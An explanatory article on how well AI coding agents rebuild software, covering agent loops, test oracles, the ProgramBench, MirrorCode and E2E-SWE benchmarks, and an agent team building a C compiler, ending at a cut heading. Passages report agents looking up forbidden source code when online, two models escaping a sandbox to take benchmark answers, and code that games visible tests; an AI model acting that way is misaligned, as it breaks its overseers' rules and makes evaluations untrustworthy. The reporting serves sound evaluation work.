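# How well AI coding agents rebuild complex software, and how well their code holds up

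## What coding agents do and what counts as reproducing a system

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it reports that the task is finished. Programmers first used these agents for small repairs. In 2026 they also use them to write whole programs, such as compilers and command-line tools, and to translate systems with a million lines of code. People who announce these results often say that the agent "reproduced" the software, but they use the word for several different tasks. Their evidence is usually that the new program passed a set of automated checks. The strength of that evidence depends on what material the agent started with and where the checks came from.

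Between 2021 and 2026, the tasks given to coding models grew from single functions to whole programs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested OpenAI's model Codex on 164 hand-written problems, each asking for one Python function. Codex solved 28.8% of them at the first try, and the general-purpose model GPT-3 solved none. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used 2,294 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 popular Python projects. The best model tested, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of them, meaning that every required test passed after the model's edit. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) and *MirrorCode*, a benchmark from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, both ask agents to rebuild existing programs without their source code. Outside the benchmarks, agents have written a C compiler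 from scratch and translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into another language.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only takes in and puts out text, so it cannot open a file. The scaffold, an ordinary program wrapped around the model, opens files for it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent (a much later product than the 2021 Codex model).

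The scaffold first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools the model may request, a description of the folders and networks the model can access, and finally the user's request. If the model responds with a tool call, such as a command to run, the scaffold carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. The loop stops when the model writes a message to the user instead.

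Anthropic's developer guide *How the agent loop works* gives a short example in which a user asks for a fix to the failing tests in auth.ts. The model requests the test command, and three tests fail. It reads the code and the test file, edits the code, and runs the tests again. All three pass. Its next message reports the fix and contains no tool request, so the session ends.

The loop ended there because the model wrote a message. Nothing in the basic loop compares that message with the state of the program. The tests did pass in this case, but the agent had read them before it made its edit. By default, Anthropic's toolkit sets no limit on cycles or spending, so an open-ended request can run for a very long time. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains how a user can stop the company's coding agent during a run with a key press, or type a correction that the model reads before its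 next step. The final message is similar whether or not anyone corrected the agent along the way.

### Tokens, context windows and compaction

Models read and write tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a short piece of text. A model's context window is the most tokens it can handle in one call, including both the prompt and the reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a window of a million tokens for the company's current models. That is about 2,500 pages, based on Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, which equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages.

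The codebases in SWE-bench average 438,000 lines, which is more than four million tokens at ten tokens a line (a rough guess). The output of the agent's commands adds more. This is too much for the agent to read at once, so it works from excerpts by searching for a name, opening a file, and reading a few hundred lines.

The prompt also grows with every cycle, because the scaffold sends the whole history each time. If each step adds *s* tokens, then *n* steps send *s* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total. After 500 steps of 1,000 tokens each, the last prompt is 500,000 tokens long and the model has received about 125 million tokens in total. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $8 per million input tokens for the company's most capable public model for technical work, so this input would cost about $1,000. Prompt caching avoids most of that cost. The provider stores its computation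 for the unchanged part of the prompt and charges $0.20 per million tokens to reuse it. Input for the same 500 steps then costs around $30, and output is charged separately at $40 per million tokens. As Bolin explains, caching saves money only if the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, so a scaffold that changes its list of tools halfway through a job loses the saving.

As the context window fills, models' recall of its contents gradually becomes less accurate, which is a bigger problem than the cost. Engineers call this context rot. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* traces it partly to the design of the models, which relate every token to every other (*n*² pairs for *n* tokens), and partly to training data in which short texts outnumber long ones.

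When a conversation nears the context limit, scaffolds use compaction: the model summarizes the earlier work, and the scaffold replaces the older text with the summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* also recommends compaction because replies get worse as a conversation gets longer. In Claude Code, the summary keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and the agent continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently.

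The agent can no longer see anything the summary omits, and Anthropic warns users that this may include detailed instructions from early in a session. If a user writes in the first hour that the program must never alter its saved files, the agent may no longer have that instruction by the thirtieth hour. Between sessions, the loss is greater. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes the company's engineers as saying that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before".

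One workaround is for users to put permanent rules in a file that the scaffold includes with every request. Agents can also keep notes on disk and reread them, or hand a piece of work to a subagent, which has its own context window and returns a summary of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. All of these methods depend on a person or model correctly predicting which details will matter later.

### Three jobs that share a name

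| Job | What the agent receives | What it must invent | Where right answers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building from a written specification | A document that describes the wanted behaviour, sometimes with tests | The design, the code, and every behaviour the document leaves open | The document, as somebody interprets it |
| Rebuilding from observed behaviour (a clean-room rebuild) | A program it can run but whose source it cannot read, usually with the user's manual | The design, the code, and the experiments that reveal the behaviour | The original program |
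| Porting from source | The original source code, usually with its tests | Equivalents for whatever the old language did automatically | The original program and its tests |

A calculator that divides whole numbers shows the difference between building from a specification, rebuilding from a running program, and porting source code. If the specification says only that the calculator "divides two whole numbers", the agent has to choose how to round −7 divided by 2. An agent rebuilding the calculator can run the original and see that it returns −3, provided it tests a negative number. An agent porting the calculator from C to Python can see the division in the source, but it must account for C rounding towards zero, which gives −3, and Python's whole-number division rounding down, which gives −4. A symbol-for-symbol translation would run but give the wrong answer whenever the exact result is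 negative and not a whole number.

Porting a program and rebuilding it are different achievements, even when the finished programs behave identically. A port can be enormous and still require few decisions about what the program should do, whereas a rebuild requires the agent to discover what the program does. Yang and colleagues even made their programs executable but unreadable, so that agents could not recover the source from the machine code.

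Real projects mix these jobs. An agent that builds from a specification may also have an existing program to compare against. Epoch AI cautions that models have probably seen the code of open-source programs during training, so an agent that isn't given the source may still rebuild some programs partly from memory.

### Tests, oracles and what passing establishes

A test suite is the set of automatic checks that a program must pass. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) divides every test into four parts: an input, the program under test, the output, and the oracle, which decides whether the output is correct. The oracle is the hard part to provide, as the review shows with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400. If the function returns "false" for 1900, checking that output requires already having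 the correct answer, from a person or some other source.

Suppose the suite checks 2023, 2024 and 2000. A function that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4 passes all three tests. It is wrong about 1900, 2100 and every other century year not divisible by 400, but the suite tests none of those years. Such gaps also occur in practice. *HumanEval*, a set of 164 problems written by Chen and colleagues, had an average of 7.7 tests per problem. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) reports that when the same model-written code was run against 80 times as many tests, measured success rates fell by up to 19.3–28.9%, and two models that had ranked below ChatGPT overtook it.

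More tests do not help when the oracle is wrong. *TinyMonOS* (2026) documents an operating system written entirely by AI and built with a compiler that AI also wrote. At one point the compiler mishandled the multiplication instruction it used to compute each list item's memory address. A test that stored items and read them back kept passing because it used the same wrong address both times. Another test had no expected result on file, and the test runner silently skipped it. The paper calls a false pass the most dangerous output an oracle can produce, since the agent trusts it and moves on, whereas a false failure at least makes the agent look again.

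An agent that can see the tests can also write code that passes them without solving the problem. A function that returns "true" for 2024 and 2000 and "false" for everything else passes the three-year suite without any arithmetic. The standard defence is held-out tests, which the agent never sees while it works, and Epoch AI uses them to rule out this kind of lookup table. Held-out tests are less effective when they miss the same cases as the visible ones. If the same people wrote both sets and never thought of 1900, a function that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year passes both.

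### Why size alone does not make software hard

A program that converts between 5,000 pairs of units might run to 100,000 lines. An agent could write the conversions in any order and check each one separately, and a mistake in one would not affect the others.

Suppose a clinic has a much smaller booking program, in which one function writes dates as text in the form 2026-04-03. Patients find the dates in their reminder letters hard to read, so an agent edits one line to make the function produce "3 April 2026". The letters look better, and the function's own test passes once the agent has updated it, but three other parts of the program break.

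- The reception screen sorts appointments by comparing dates as text, which worked while the year came first. Now 10 May appears above 3 April, because the character 1 comes before the character 3.
- The nightly billing export finds the month by splitting each date at its hyphens. There are no hyphens any more, and the export crashes.
- A clean-up script deletes old backups by comparing the first four characters of each file's name, which is a date, with "2019". The backup from 3 April survives. The one from 10 May is gone by morning, because "10 M" sorts before "2019".

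Only the crash is obvious. Searching the code for the function's name would not find the export or the clean-up script, because both read saved files and never call the function. To make the edit safely, the agent needs to know that code elsewhere relies on the year coming first and on the hyphens, but this isn't written down anywhere. The agent may have read the clean-up script two hours earlier and lost that detail in a compaction.

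A program with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of parts that could affect each other, which is 45 pairs for 10 parts and 499,500 for 1,000. Good design keeps nearly all of those pairs unconnected. The remaining connections, especially the undocumented ones, make the program hard to change.

The human fixes that Jimenez and colleagues collected averaged 32.8 lines, in codebases that averaged 438,000. Claude 2's success rate rose from 1.96% to 4.8% when the researchers gave it the files that the human fix had changed, and to 5.9% when they also hid everything except the code around the changed lines. Finding the right place was therefore part of the difficulty, but most of the failures remained even when the model was shown where to look. Today's models are far stronger, but the job still requires a great deal of knowledge to write a few lines. The benchmark also checks whether a fix causes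 damage elsewhere. Besides the tests for the fix itself, the median task has 51 tests of things that worked before.

### Questions to ask of any claim

1. What did the agent receive? A specification, a running program and the full source code make for different jobs. Internet access matters too, and so does the chance that the model saw the original in training.

2. Who wrote the tests? Tests from the maintainers of the original program, or expected results recorded by running it, come from outside the agent's own understanding. If the agent wrote both the code and the tests, one misreading can produce an error in the code and a test that approves it.

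3. Which tests did the agent never see, and how many did the program pass? "Nearly all" is weaker than it sounds. As Yang and colleagues point out, a single failed test can indicate a fundamental flaw.

4. What did people do? They may have written the specification, built the scaffold, corrected the agent along the way, or picked the best of many attempts. The last is easy to overlook. Codex solved 28.8% of its problems with one attempt each, and 70.2% when Chen and colleagues allowed it 100 attempts and counted any success. An agent with a one-in-ten chance per run has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent runs.

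5. What did it cost? The figure should include the failed runs and the hours that people spent, and it needs a date, because prices move. Claude Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less per token than the version before it.

6. What happened afterwards? Test results describe the program on the day the agent stopped. It matters whether anyone has since used the program for real work, who repairs it, and how often a later change has broken something that used to work, which programmers call a regression.

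## Testing whether an agent can rebuild a program from its behaviour

Rebuilding a program from its behaviour is the easiest of the three jobs to grade, because the original program supplies the right answers. Two benchmarks, MirrorCode and ProgramBench, work this way. Epoch AI and the evaluation group METR announced MirrorCode in April 2026 and released it in full in June, while Meta published ProgramBench in May. Their results looked incompatible, because Claude Opus 4.7 completely rebuilt none of ProgramBench's 200 programs but had a solve rate of 56% on MirrorCode.

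### ProgramBench

Yang and colleagues built ProgramBench from open-source command-line programs, including FFmpeg (which converts audio and video), the database SQLite and the PHP interpreter. The programs range from 212 to 2.7 million lines of code, with a median of 8,635. The agent under test gets the compiled program, its usage documentation, and any files it could not reasonably make, such as images to process. It can run the program but cannot read the compiled file. It has no internet access, may write the replacement in any language, and must stop after six hours or 1,000 steps.

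The agent never sees the tests, which were written by a second agent that could read the source code. The second agent ran the original program on varied inputs and recorded the printed text, the files created, and the exit code (a number that signals success or failure). It then measured which lines of the source those inputs had reached and wrote more tests for the remaining lines. Yang and colleagues threw out any test that the original did not pass every time or that a dummy program could pass. A dummy program passed 18.5% of the tests on average without a tool that flagged weak checks, and 3.7% with it.

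The finished suites have a median of 770 tests per program. On average they run 79.7% of the source lines, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests, though the figure for FFmpeg is only 46.7%. Running a line is also a weak standard, because a test can do so without checking the result.

It is debatable whether these tests are fair to an agent that cannot read the source. Yang and colleagues argue that they are, since the agent can discover any behaviour a test expects by running the same command on the original. They audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented option. But an agent may never think of running the command that reveals the behaviour. If a program treats files with Windows line endings differently, an agent without the source finds out only by trying such a file, while the agent that wrote the tests could see the special case in the code. In *ProgramBench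 Vetted*, Vetto, a company that builds tasks of this kind, also reports finding duplicated tests, faulty environments, ways to cheat and unfair requirements. It built its own set of 50 tasks with stricter checks.

In the first experiment, none of the nine models resolved any program. Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs (six of them). Opus 4.6 did so on 2.5% and Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6%. The other six models did not reach 95% on any program. All the models tended to do better on the same small utilities and worse on the same complex systems.

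The models' score of zero on ProgramBench lasted about a week. Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's designers, announced on 12 May that GPT-5.5 had solved a first program. It succeeded at two of its higher effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it acts, using C at one and Python at the other. BestHub's *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark* identifies the program as cmatrix, a small novelty program that fills the terminal with falling characters. The Python version cost $3.17. BestHub also counts 26 programs on which GPT-5.5 passed at least 95% of the tests.

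The setup had changed since the first experiment, in which Yang and colleagues ran every model at its default settings. Opus 4.7 averaged 93 calls and $3.81 per program in that experiment. At its highest setting, it made 178 calls on cmatrix alone, for $10.74, and still failed 19 tests. GPT-5.5 was not in the first experiment, so its lead over the May results reflects both a newer model and more effort.

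By October 2026, according to a copy of the benchmark's leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 passed at least 95% of the tests on 141 programs (70.5%), up from six for Opus 4.7 in May. Opus 5.5 rebuilt at most 141 programs completely, and probably fewer, because a program with 770 tests can fail 38 of them and still meet the 95% mark.

Scaffolds for the benchmark have also changed. In *SpecFirst* (2026), the agent experiments with the original program and writes a specification from what it finds before writing any code. *HarnessPro* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 a fixed routine of probing the program, building a replacement, checking it against the original, and reserving time for a clean rebuild at the end. A score from either setup measures the model and the scaffold together, so it is not directly comparable with the zeros from May.

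### MirrorCode

The agent in MirrorCode also gets documentation and a program it can run but not read, and it has no internet access. The important difference is that it also sees some of the tests. Epoch AI holds back 34% of them on average. While it works, the agent can call a tool that scores its code on the visible tests. To pass a test, the new program must print exactly the same text as the original, including error messages. The agent solves the task only if its program passes every test, visible and held-out.

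Epoch AI runs the finished code in a separate environment that contains no copy of the original, so a program that calls the original fails. Epoch AI also ran a trial in which it told agents to cheat, and none succeeded against the current scaffold.

Budgets are far larger than usual for coding benchmarks, where a task often costs $1 to $10. On the current leaderboard, each attempt may use up to 10 billion tokens and seven days. Even if all of those tokens were cached input, they would cost $2,000 at the Claude Fable 5.2 price given earlier. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that in the original experiments, which had no time limit, one run on a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

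The best-known result concerns gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on an edge case in a rarely used command for date annotations, so the task is unsolved under MirrorCode's own rule. Epoch AI's description of the result as near-perfect seems reasonable, but calling it a success applies a looser standard than the benchmark's scoring does.

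The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives the solve rates at the June launch: 56% for Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. All the models reliably rebuilt small programs, but none solved any task in the largest category. Failed attempts typically passed 90% or more of the tests.

The MirrorCode paper, as quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*, reports that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, and four more had a run that scored over 99%. This count is more favourable to the agents because it takes the best run for each program, whichever model produced it. It is good evidence of what agents can sometimes do, but the 56% figure is more relevant to someone paying for one attempt with one model.

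The current leaderboard drops the small programs and keeps 15 medium and large ones. The agent must rebuild each in two languages, generally Go and Ada (much less public code exists for Ada). Epoch AI runs each task three times and reports the average rate of perfect solutions. It warns that these scores are not directly comparable with the paper's, so a report of a MirrorCode percentage should include the configuration as well as the date.

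A reader's comment under Epoch AI's newsletter objects that most of the target programs are collections of standard functions with little architecture, which an agent can write one at a time. The objection has some merit, since a toolkit with 40 commands may be more like the unit converter in the previous section than the clinic's booking program, in which case its line count overstates the difficulty. But a program that divides neatly into parts is not necessarily easy. Agents struggled most with ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and much of ruff is a long list of separate checks.

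### Why the same model scored 0% and 56%

Program size explains only part of the gap. FFmpeg is far larger than gotree, and unsurprisingly no agent rebuilt it in six hours. But half of ProgramBench's programs have fewer than 8,635 lines, which is just over half the length of gotree, and Opus 4.7 completed none of those either.

The visible tests probably matter more. Suppose a calendar program starts its weeks on Sunday but switches to Monday under one option, and the agent misses the switch. In MirrorCode, the agent can learn of the mistake from a failed visible test. In ProgramBench, it could find the mistake by running both programs with that option and comparing the output, but it has to think of the comparison itself. Visible tests also indicate which of a program's behaviours the graders care about.

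The effect of the budget is harder to judge. ProgramBench's limits rarely stopped a run. The agent chose to submit its program in 98.1% of 1,800 runs, while 1.9% ran out of time and a single run reached 1,000 steps. Yang and colleagues conclude that the limits did not hold the models back. This is convincing for the time limit, but the agents might still have done better with more work. GPT 5.4 stopped after 16 calls on average, having spent 33 cents, and in 39.5% of its runs it never changed a file after writing it. It is very unlikely to have finished the job, but it had no failing test to make that obvious.

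A large budget and visible tests therefore make each other more useful. An agent with billions of tokens may stop early if it sees no sign of an error, and an agent with a list of failing tests needs the budget to work through them. Giving ProgramBench's agents seven days and changing nothing else would probably have helped much less than the difference in budgets suggests.

Both scaffolds were simple. ProgramBench used mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal program that lets a model run commands. MirrorCode's scaffold adds a file editor, compaction for long runs and the tool that scores code on the visible tests. Epoch AI also sets reasoning effort to high in its current leaderboard runs for models that have that option, whereas ProgramBench's first runs used the defaults.

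The two benchmarks also got their tests from different places. MirrorCode's tests come from the original projects' suites, real-world data and cases generated with a language model. ProgramBench's test writer looked for lines of source code that no test had reached. Such lines often handle unusual situations, so ProgramBench's tests may well be harder on average for an agent that can't see the source, though nobody has run both kinds of test on the same rebuilt program.

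Scoring explains little of the gap, since both headline figures require every test to pass. It has more effect on how people describe the results. A ProgramBench run that passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests would count as a failure and leave the model's score at zero, while MirrorCode presents the same result on gotree as its showcase example.

Yang and colleagues varied the programming language and internet access in follow-up experiments, but they did not add visible tests, so how much each condition contributed is a matter of judgement. The comparison does show that, within a few weeks of each other, it was defensible to conclude either that Opus 4.7 can rebuild programs or that it cannot, depending on whether the agent could check its work against the graders' examples.

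### Giving the agent a written specification

A third benchmark, *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026), gives the agent an empty folder and a written specification, with no program to observe. A Meta team that includes ProgramBench's lead author published it in October. Each of the 186 tasks is based on a real open-source project, and the median project has 7,360 lines. For each task, a software engineer working with a language model writes the tests and then a specification, typically about 17,000 characters long, that covers every behaviour in the tests. The agent works offline for up to four hours. The graders then install its project on a fresh system and run the hidden tests.

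Claude Opus 5 resolved 67.7% of the tasks in a single attempt, averaged over four runs. Claude Fable 5 resolved 65.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol 61.2% and the weakest of the 13 models 11.7%. Opus 4.6 resolved 22.6% of these tasks but none of the programs in the earlier ProgramBench, which used a similarly simple scaffold and original projects of similar size. Opus 4.6 ran at high effort here, which accounts for some of the difference. The rest presumably arises because these tasks describe the required behaviour in writing and have far fewer tests, a median of 38 per task.

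Those advantages also limit what the score means. The specification covers only what the tests check, and its writers may leave out functions that are trivial or hard to test. An agent that resolves a task has therefore built only the original project's features that the specification includes. Existing users may depend on other features, so resolving the task does not show that the agent's version could replace the original for them.

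The benchmark's designers, Ding and colleagues, took unusual care to ensure that a correct program could pass the tasks they selected. As evidence that other benchmarks have this problem, they cite an OpenAI audit that found material faults in 59.4% of 138 often-failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a later version of SWE-bench. They had models compare every test with the specification, ran agents on the tasks, and examined each failure to see whether the agent or the test was at fault. After repairing the faults, they checked 744 attempts by four models. In 29 of them, the judge attributed at least one failure to the task. Removing those failures would have turned 16 of the 744 attempts (2.2%) into successes.

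The judge, Claude Opus 5, was also the top-scoring model and one of the four whose attempts it examined. It may have assessed its own work too leniently or too harshly, but the error would have to be very large to change the overall finding that most failures came from the agents' code.

Ding and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at different effort settings. Both models resolved more tasks at each step up from "low" to "xhigh". Raising Opus 4.8 from "xhigh" to the maximum used many more tokens and brought no further improvement. These results support the suspicion that ProgramBench's default settings understated what the models could do in May, though ProgramBench's tasks are different enough that the size of the effect may not carry over.

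### What a perfect score demands

In all three benchmarks, a program counts as "solved" or "resolved" only if it passes every test. Ding and colleagues' reasons are that one missing behaviour can make a program useless even if everything else works, and that the fraction of tests passed depends on how many tests each feature has. A feature with 50 tests counts fifty times as much as an equally important feature with one.

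The price of this rule is that the number of tests strongly affects the score. If a program passes each test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent, it passes all *n* tests with probability *p*ⁿ. For a program that passes each test with probability 0.999, the results are:

| Test suite | Number of tests | Chance of passing them all |
|---|---:|---:|
| Median E2E-SWE task | 38 | 96% |
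| Median ProgramBench program | 770 | 46% |
| gotree in MirrorCode | 2,001 | 14% |
| Largest ProgramBench suite | 14,645 | about 1 in 2.3 million |

The same calculation shows that the headline figures are barely comparable. With 38 independent tests per task, a success rate of 67.7% implies about a 0.99 probability of passing each test. An agent with that reliability would pass a suite of 770 tests about once in 2,700 attempts. On these assumptions, an agent could lead E2E-SWE and score zero on ProgramBench even if it were equally likely to pass each individual test on both.

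The formula also applies to mistakes in the tests. If one test in a thousand wrongly rejects a correct program, 54% of 770-test suites contain at least one such test, and no correct program can get a perfect score on those suites. Yang and colleagues require the original program to pass every test, which removes the simplest errors but not tests that depend on an accidental detail of the original's output, so their audit looked for such details. They found five tasks where the output could plausibly depend on the implementation, but no tests that checked that output.

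Real failures are not independent, because many tests run the same code. BestHub reports that two bugs caused all 19 of Opus 4.7's test failures on cmatrix. One bug made the program treat capital and small letters as different when comparing colour names, so a whole group of tests failed together.

Suppose 770 tests are divided into 40 groups, and the tests in each group all pass or all fail together. If each group passes with probability 0.999, each test still does too, but the chance of a perfect score is 0.999⁴⁰, or 96%, compared with 46% if all the tests were independent. For a given average pass rate, shared code therefore makes perfect scores more likely than the simple formula predicts. It also means that the number of failed tests overstates how much is wrong with a program. For example, a program that leaves out the line break at the end of its output might fail every exact-match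 test.

*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes how Replit, whose platform lets people build software by instructing an agent, tests models on 17 web products. An agent builds each product through a series of feature requests, and a second agent then tests it in a browser, following an average of 32 test plans per product (544 in total). The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. If each plan had an independent 98% chance of passing, about 52% of builds would pass all 32. The actual figure is higher, as would be expected if failures cluster in particular products, although the 98% and 65% may come from different models.

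A 98% pass rate could mean one small bug or a dozen serious ones, so a list of the failed tests, grouped by cause, is much more informative. The edge case in gotree affects a command that few people use, and a user could reasonably accept it. A single failed test on saving files would lower the pass rate by the same amount but would be much harder to accept.

### Memory of the original code

The original programs in ProgramBench and MirrorCode are open source, so a model may partly remember their code. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces ProgramBench's instructions, which tell the agent to work from observation alone "even if you recognize what the executable is". Testers can cut the network connection to stop the agent from looking up the source, but they have no way to stop it from using what it remembers.

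Cutting off internet access was necessary. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with internet access, while still telling the models that cheating was forbidden. Nine language-model judges read the record of each run, and a majority flagged cheating in 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's tasks, 21% of Opus 4.6's, 20% of Gemini 3 Flash's and 1% of GPT 5 mini's. In most of these cases the model had looked up the source code. The exact rates are uncertain, since the judges disagreed on 40–57% of the tasks for the three stronger models. But they are high enough that a claim of a "from scratch" rebuild means little if the agent was online and nobody checked what it downloaded.

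A sandbox (a sealed environment for running an agent) is not always secure either. Clark describes an incident from the summer of 2026 in which two OpenAI models, while being tested on a hacking benchmark, broke out of their sandbox and took the solutions from a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Those models were unusually well equipped for this because the task was hacking and OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse it. Still, "no internet access" describes what the testers intended, and they have to check the logs to confirm that the agent stayed offline.

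It is harder to detect whether a model is remembering the original code. Yang and colleagues tried to make such memory less useful by forcing models to write each program in a different language from the original. If the models had mostly been reciting code, all of them should have done worse. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 did noticeably worse, but the three GPT models each improved by 4.2%, and the others hardly changed. The Claude models may have been relying partly on remembered code, or they may have been choosing the most suitable language and could no longer do so. Language models are also good at translating remembered code, so the experiment could miss a good deal of recall.

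Epoch AI screened its target programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results but may have contributed. That seems right, because a screen for memorised code could easily miss vaguer knowledge that would still help, such as which features a program has or how its error messages are usually worded.

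The finished programs offer some further evidence against wholesale copying. Among ProgramBench solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median length was 1,173 lines, against 3,068 for the originals, and the code was organised quite differently. Vetto adds a theoretical argument that a model that has seen a program's code may still be unable to reconstruct it from the program's behaviour. It compares this to the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A". This is only an analogy, and the agent often has more to go on than behaviour. If the documentation names the program, the model can start from that name.

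MirrorCode keeps three of its 25 programs private, which stops future models from training on those benchmark tasks. Keeping them private does not help if the original source code was already public. A cleaner test would use programs that have never been published or were written after the model's training data ended.

Epoch AI expects the abilities it measured to carry over to unseen code. A company that wants to replace an in-house program can test this expectation cheaply on a small internal tool whose source code has never been shared outside the company. It can record a few hundred of the tool's outputs, show the agent two-thirds of them, and check how many of the rest the rebuilt version reproduces.

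## Building a system from scratch with teams of agents

MirrorCode, ProgramBench and E2E-SWE test agents on programs that one agent could plausibly finish alone, and each benchmark's designers grade the results. For bigger projects, people have tried teams of agents working in parallel on one codebase. Whoever runs the team has to supply the tests and keep the agents from choosing the same task or overwriting each other's work.

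One of the best-documented projects is a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler in the language Rust. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted it to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

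### How the compiler team worked

Claude Code normally does part of a long job and then waits for the user. Carlini put it inside a short script that starts a new session whenever the last one ends. The script is designed to run indefinitely, though one agent accidentally killed the script that was running it. Each session begins in a fresh sandbox with no memory of earlier sessions. The prompt asks the agent to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its progress, choose the next piece, and continue until the result is perfect.

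The agents shared a repository run by Git, a tool that records changes to code and combines changes from several contributors. They had no leader and could not send each other messages. A typical session went as follows:

1. The agent reads the progress notes left by earlier sessions and picks a task, usually the next obvious one.
2. It claims the task by adding a small text file, such as parse_if_statement.txt, to a shared folder. If another agent has already claimed that task, Git forces the second agent to pick a different one.
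3. It works on its own copy of the code and runs the tests.
4. It merges in the other agents' changes, uploads the result and deletes its claim.

Carlini spent most of the effort on the tests and the agents' environment. Nobody was directing the agents, so the tests determined what they worked on, and a faulty test could lead them to solve the wrong problem. The test program printed only a few lines and saved the details to a file, because long output fills the context window. Agents have no sense of time and would spend hours on full test runs, so a fast option ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. The sample differed between agents but stayed fixed for each one, so that an agent could recognise a regression.

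Some agents had permanent roles. One merged duplicate code, because the agents often rewrote functions that already existed. Others worked on the compiler's speed, the efficiency of the code it produced, the documentation, and the overall design from an experienced Rust programmer's perspective.

### Why the Linux kernel stopped the team

Early on, hundreds of tests were failing, so each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent took a different open-source program, such as SQLite or Redis, and worked on getting it to compile.

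The agents could not divide up the kernel this way. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the other agents' fixes, so sixteen agents made no more progress than one.

Carlini got the work moving again by using GCC, a mature and widely used C compiler. Each file in a C program is compiled separately, so two compilers can split the work. A new test script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the remaining files with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in those remaining files. If it failed, the script could recompile some of them with GCC and try again to narrow the search.

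Suppose a kernel has 2,000 files and the new compiler compiles 40 of them incorrectly. If it compiles the whole kernel, all 16 agents see the same crash. If each agent instead tests it on 50 random files, each set contains one bad file on average, and two agents' bad files are usually different. An agent can then find its bad file in about six builds by repeatedly halving the set.

Some files worked on their own but failed when paired with another file, so the agents also had to search for failing combinations. These faults were in the connections between parts, as in the clinic's booking program.

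The method needs an existing program that does the same job and whose parts can be swapped with the new program's. A team building a new kind of product has no equivalent of GCC, so it can't use this method.

### What the agents built and what Carlini supplied

The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000, or about $10 a session. The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million. The finished compiler has 100,000 lines, so they wrote 1,400 tokens for each line. If a line averages ten tokens, less than 1% of what they wrote ended up in the compiler. The rest was reasoning, commands, and code that the agents later replaced.

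The compiler can build a version of Linux that boots on three families of processor. It also compiles FFmpeg, SQLite, PostgreSQL and the game Doom, and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. A high pass rate doesn't guarantee that a compiler works on large real projects. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had already produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any such project. The suites also leave out many unusual programs, so engineers also test compilers by fuzzing.

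Carlini reports several limits. The compiler's assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, were still unreliable, so the demonstration used GCC's. The compiler also calls GCC for a small piece of start-up code on x86 processors, because its own version came to over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. The programs it compiles run more slowly, even with all optimisations on, than those GCC compiles with all optimisations off, and it cannot compile some projects.

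| Part of the work | Carlini | The agents |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Chose the goal, the language and parts of the architecture | Worked out the rest |
| Code | Left it to the agents | Wrote and merged 100,000 lines |
| Tests | Found test suites, wrote checking scripts, added tests after seeing mistakes | Ran the tests and fixed the failures |
| Division of work | Wrote the claim system and assigned the special roles | Chose individual tasks |
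| Linux kernel | Devised the mixture with GCC | Found and fixed the bugs |

The $20,000 covers the models but not Carlini's time. "Without active human intervention" fairly describes the coding, but a person noticed that the agents were stuck on the kernel and worked out why. Carlini calls the compiler a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access. They could still run GCC, though, and Opus 4.6 was very probably trained on the source code of open-source compilers.

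Near the end, new features and fixes often broke parts of the compiler that had worked. Carlini added automatic checks on every change, which helped, but several attempts to remove the remaining limitations still failed. Carlini concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do, and more agents would probably not have changed that.

### Cursor's browser

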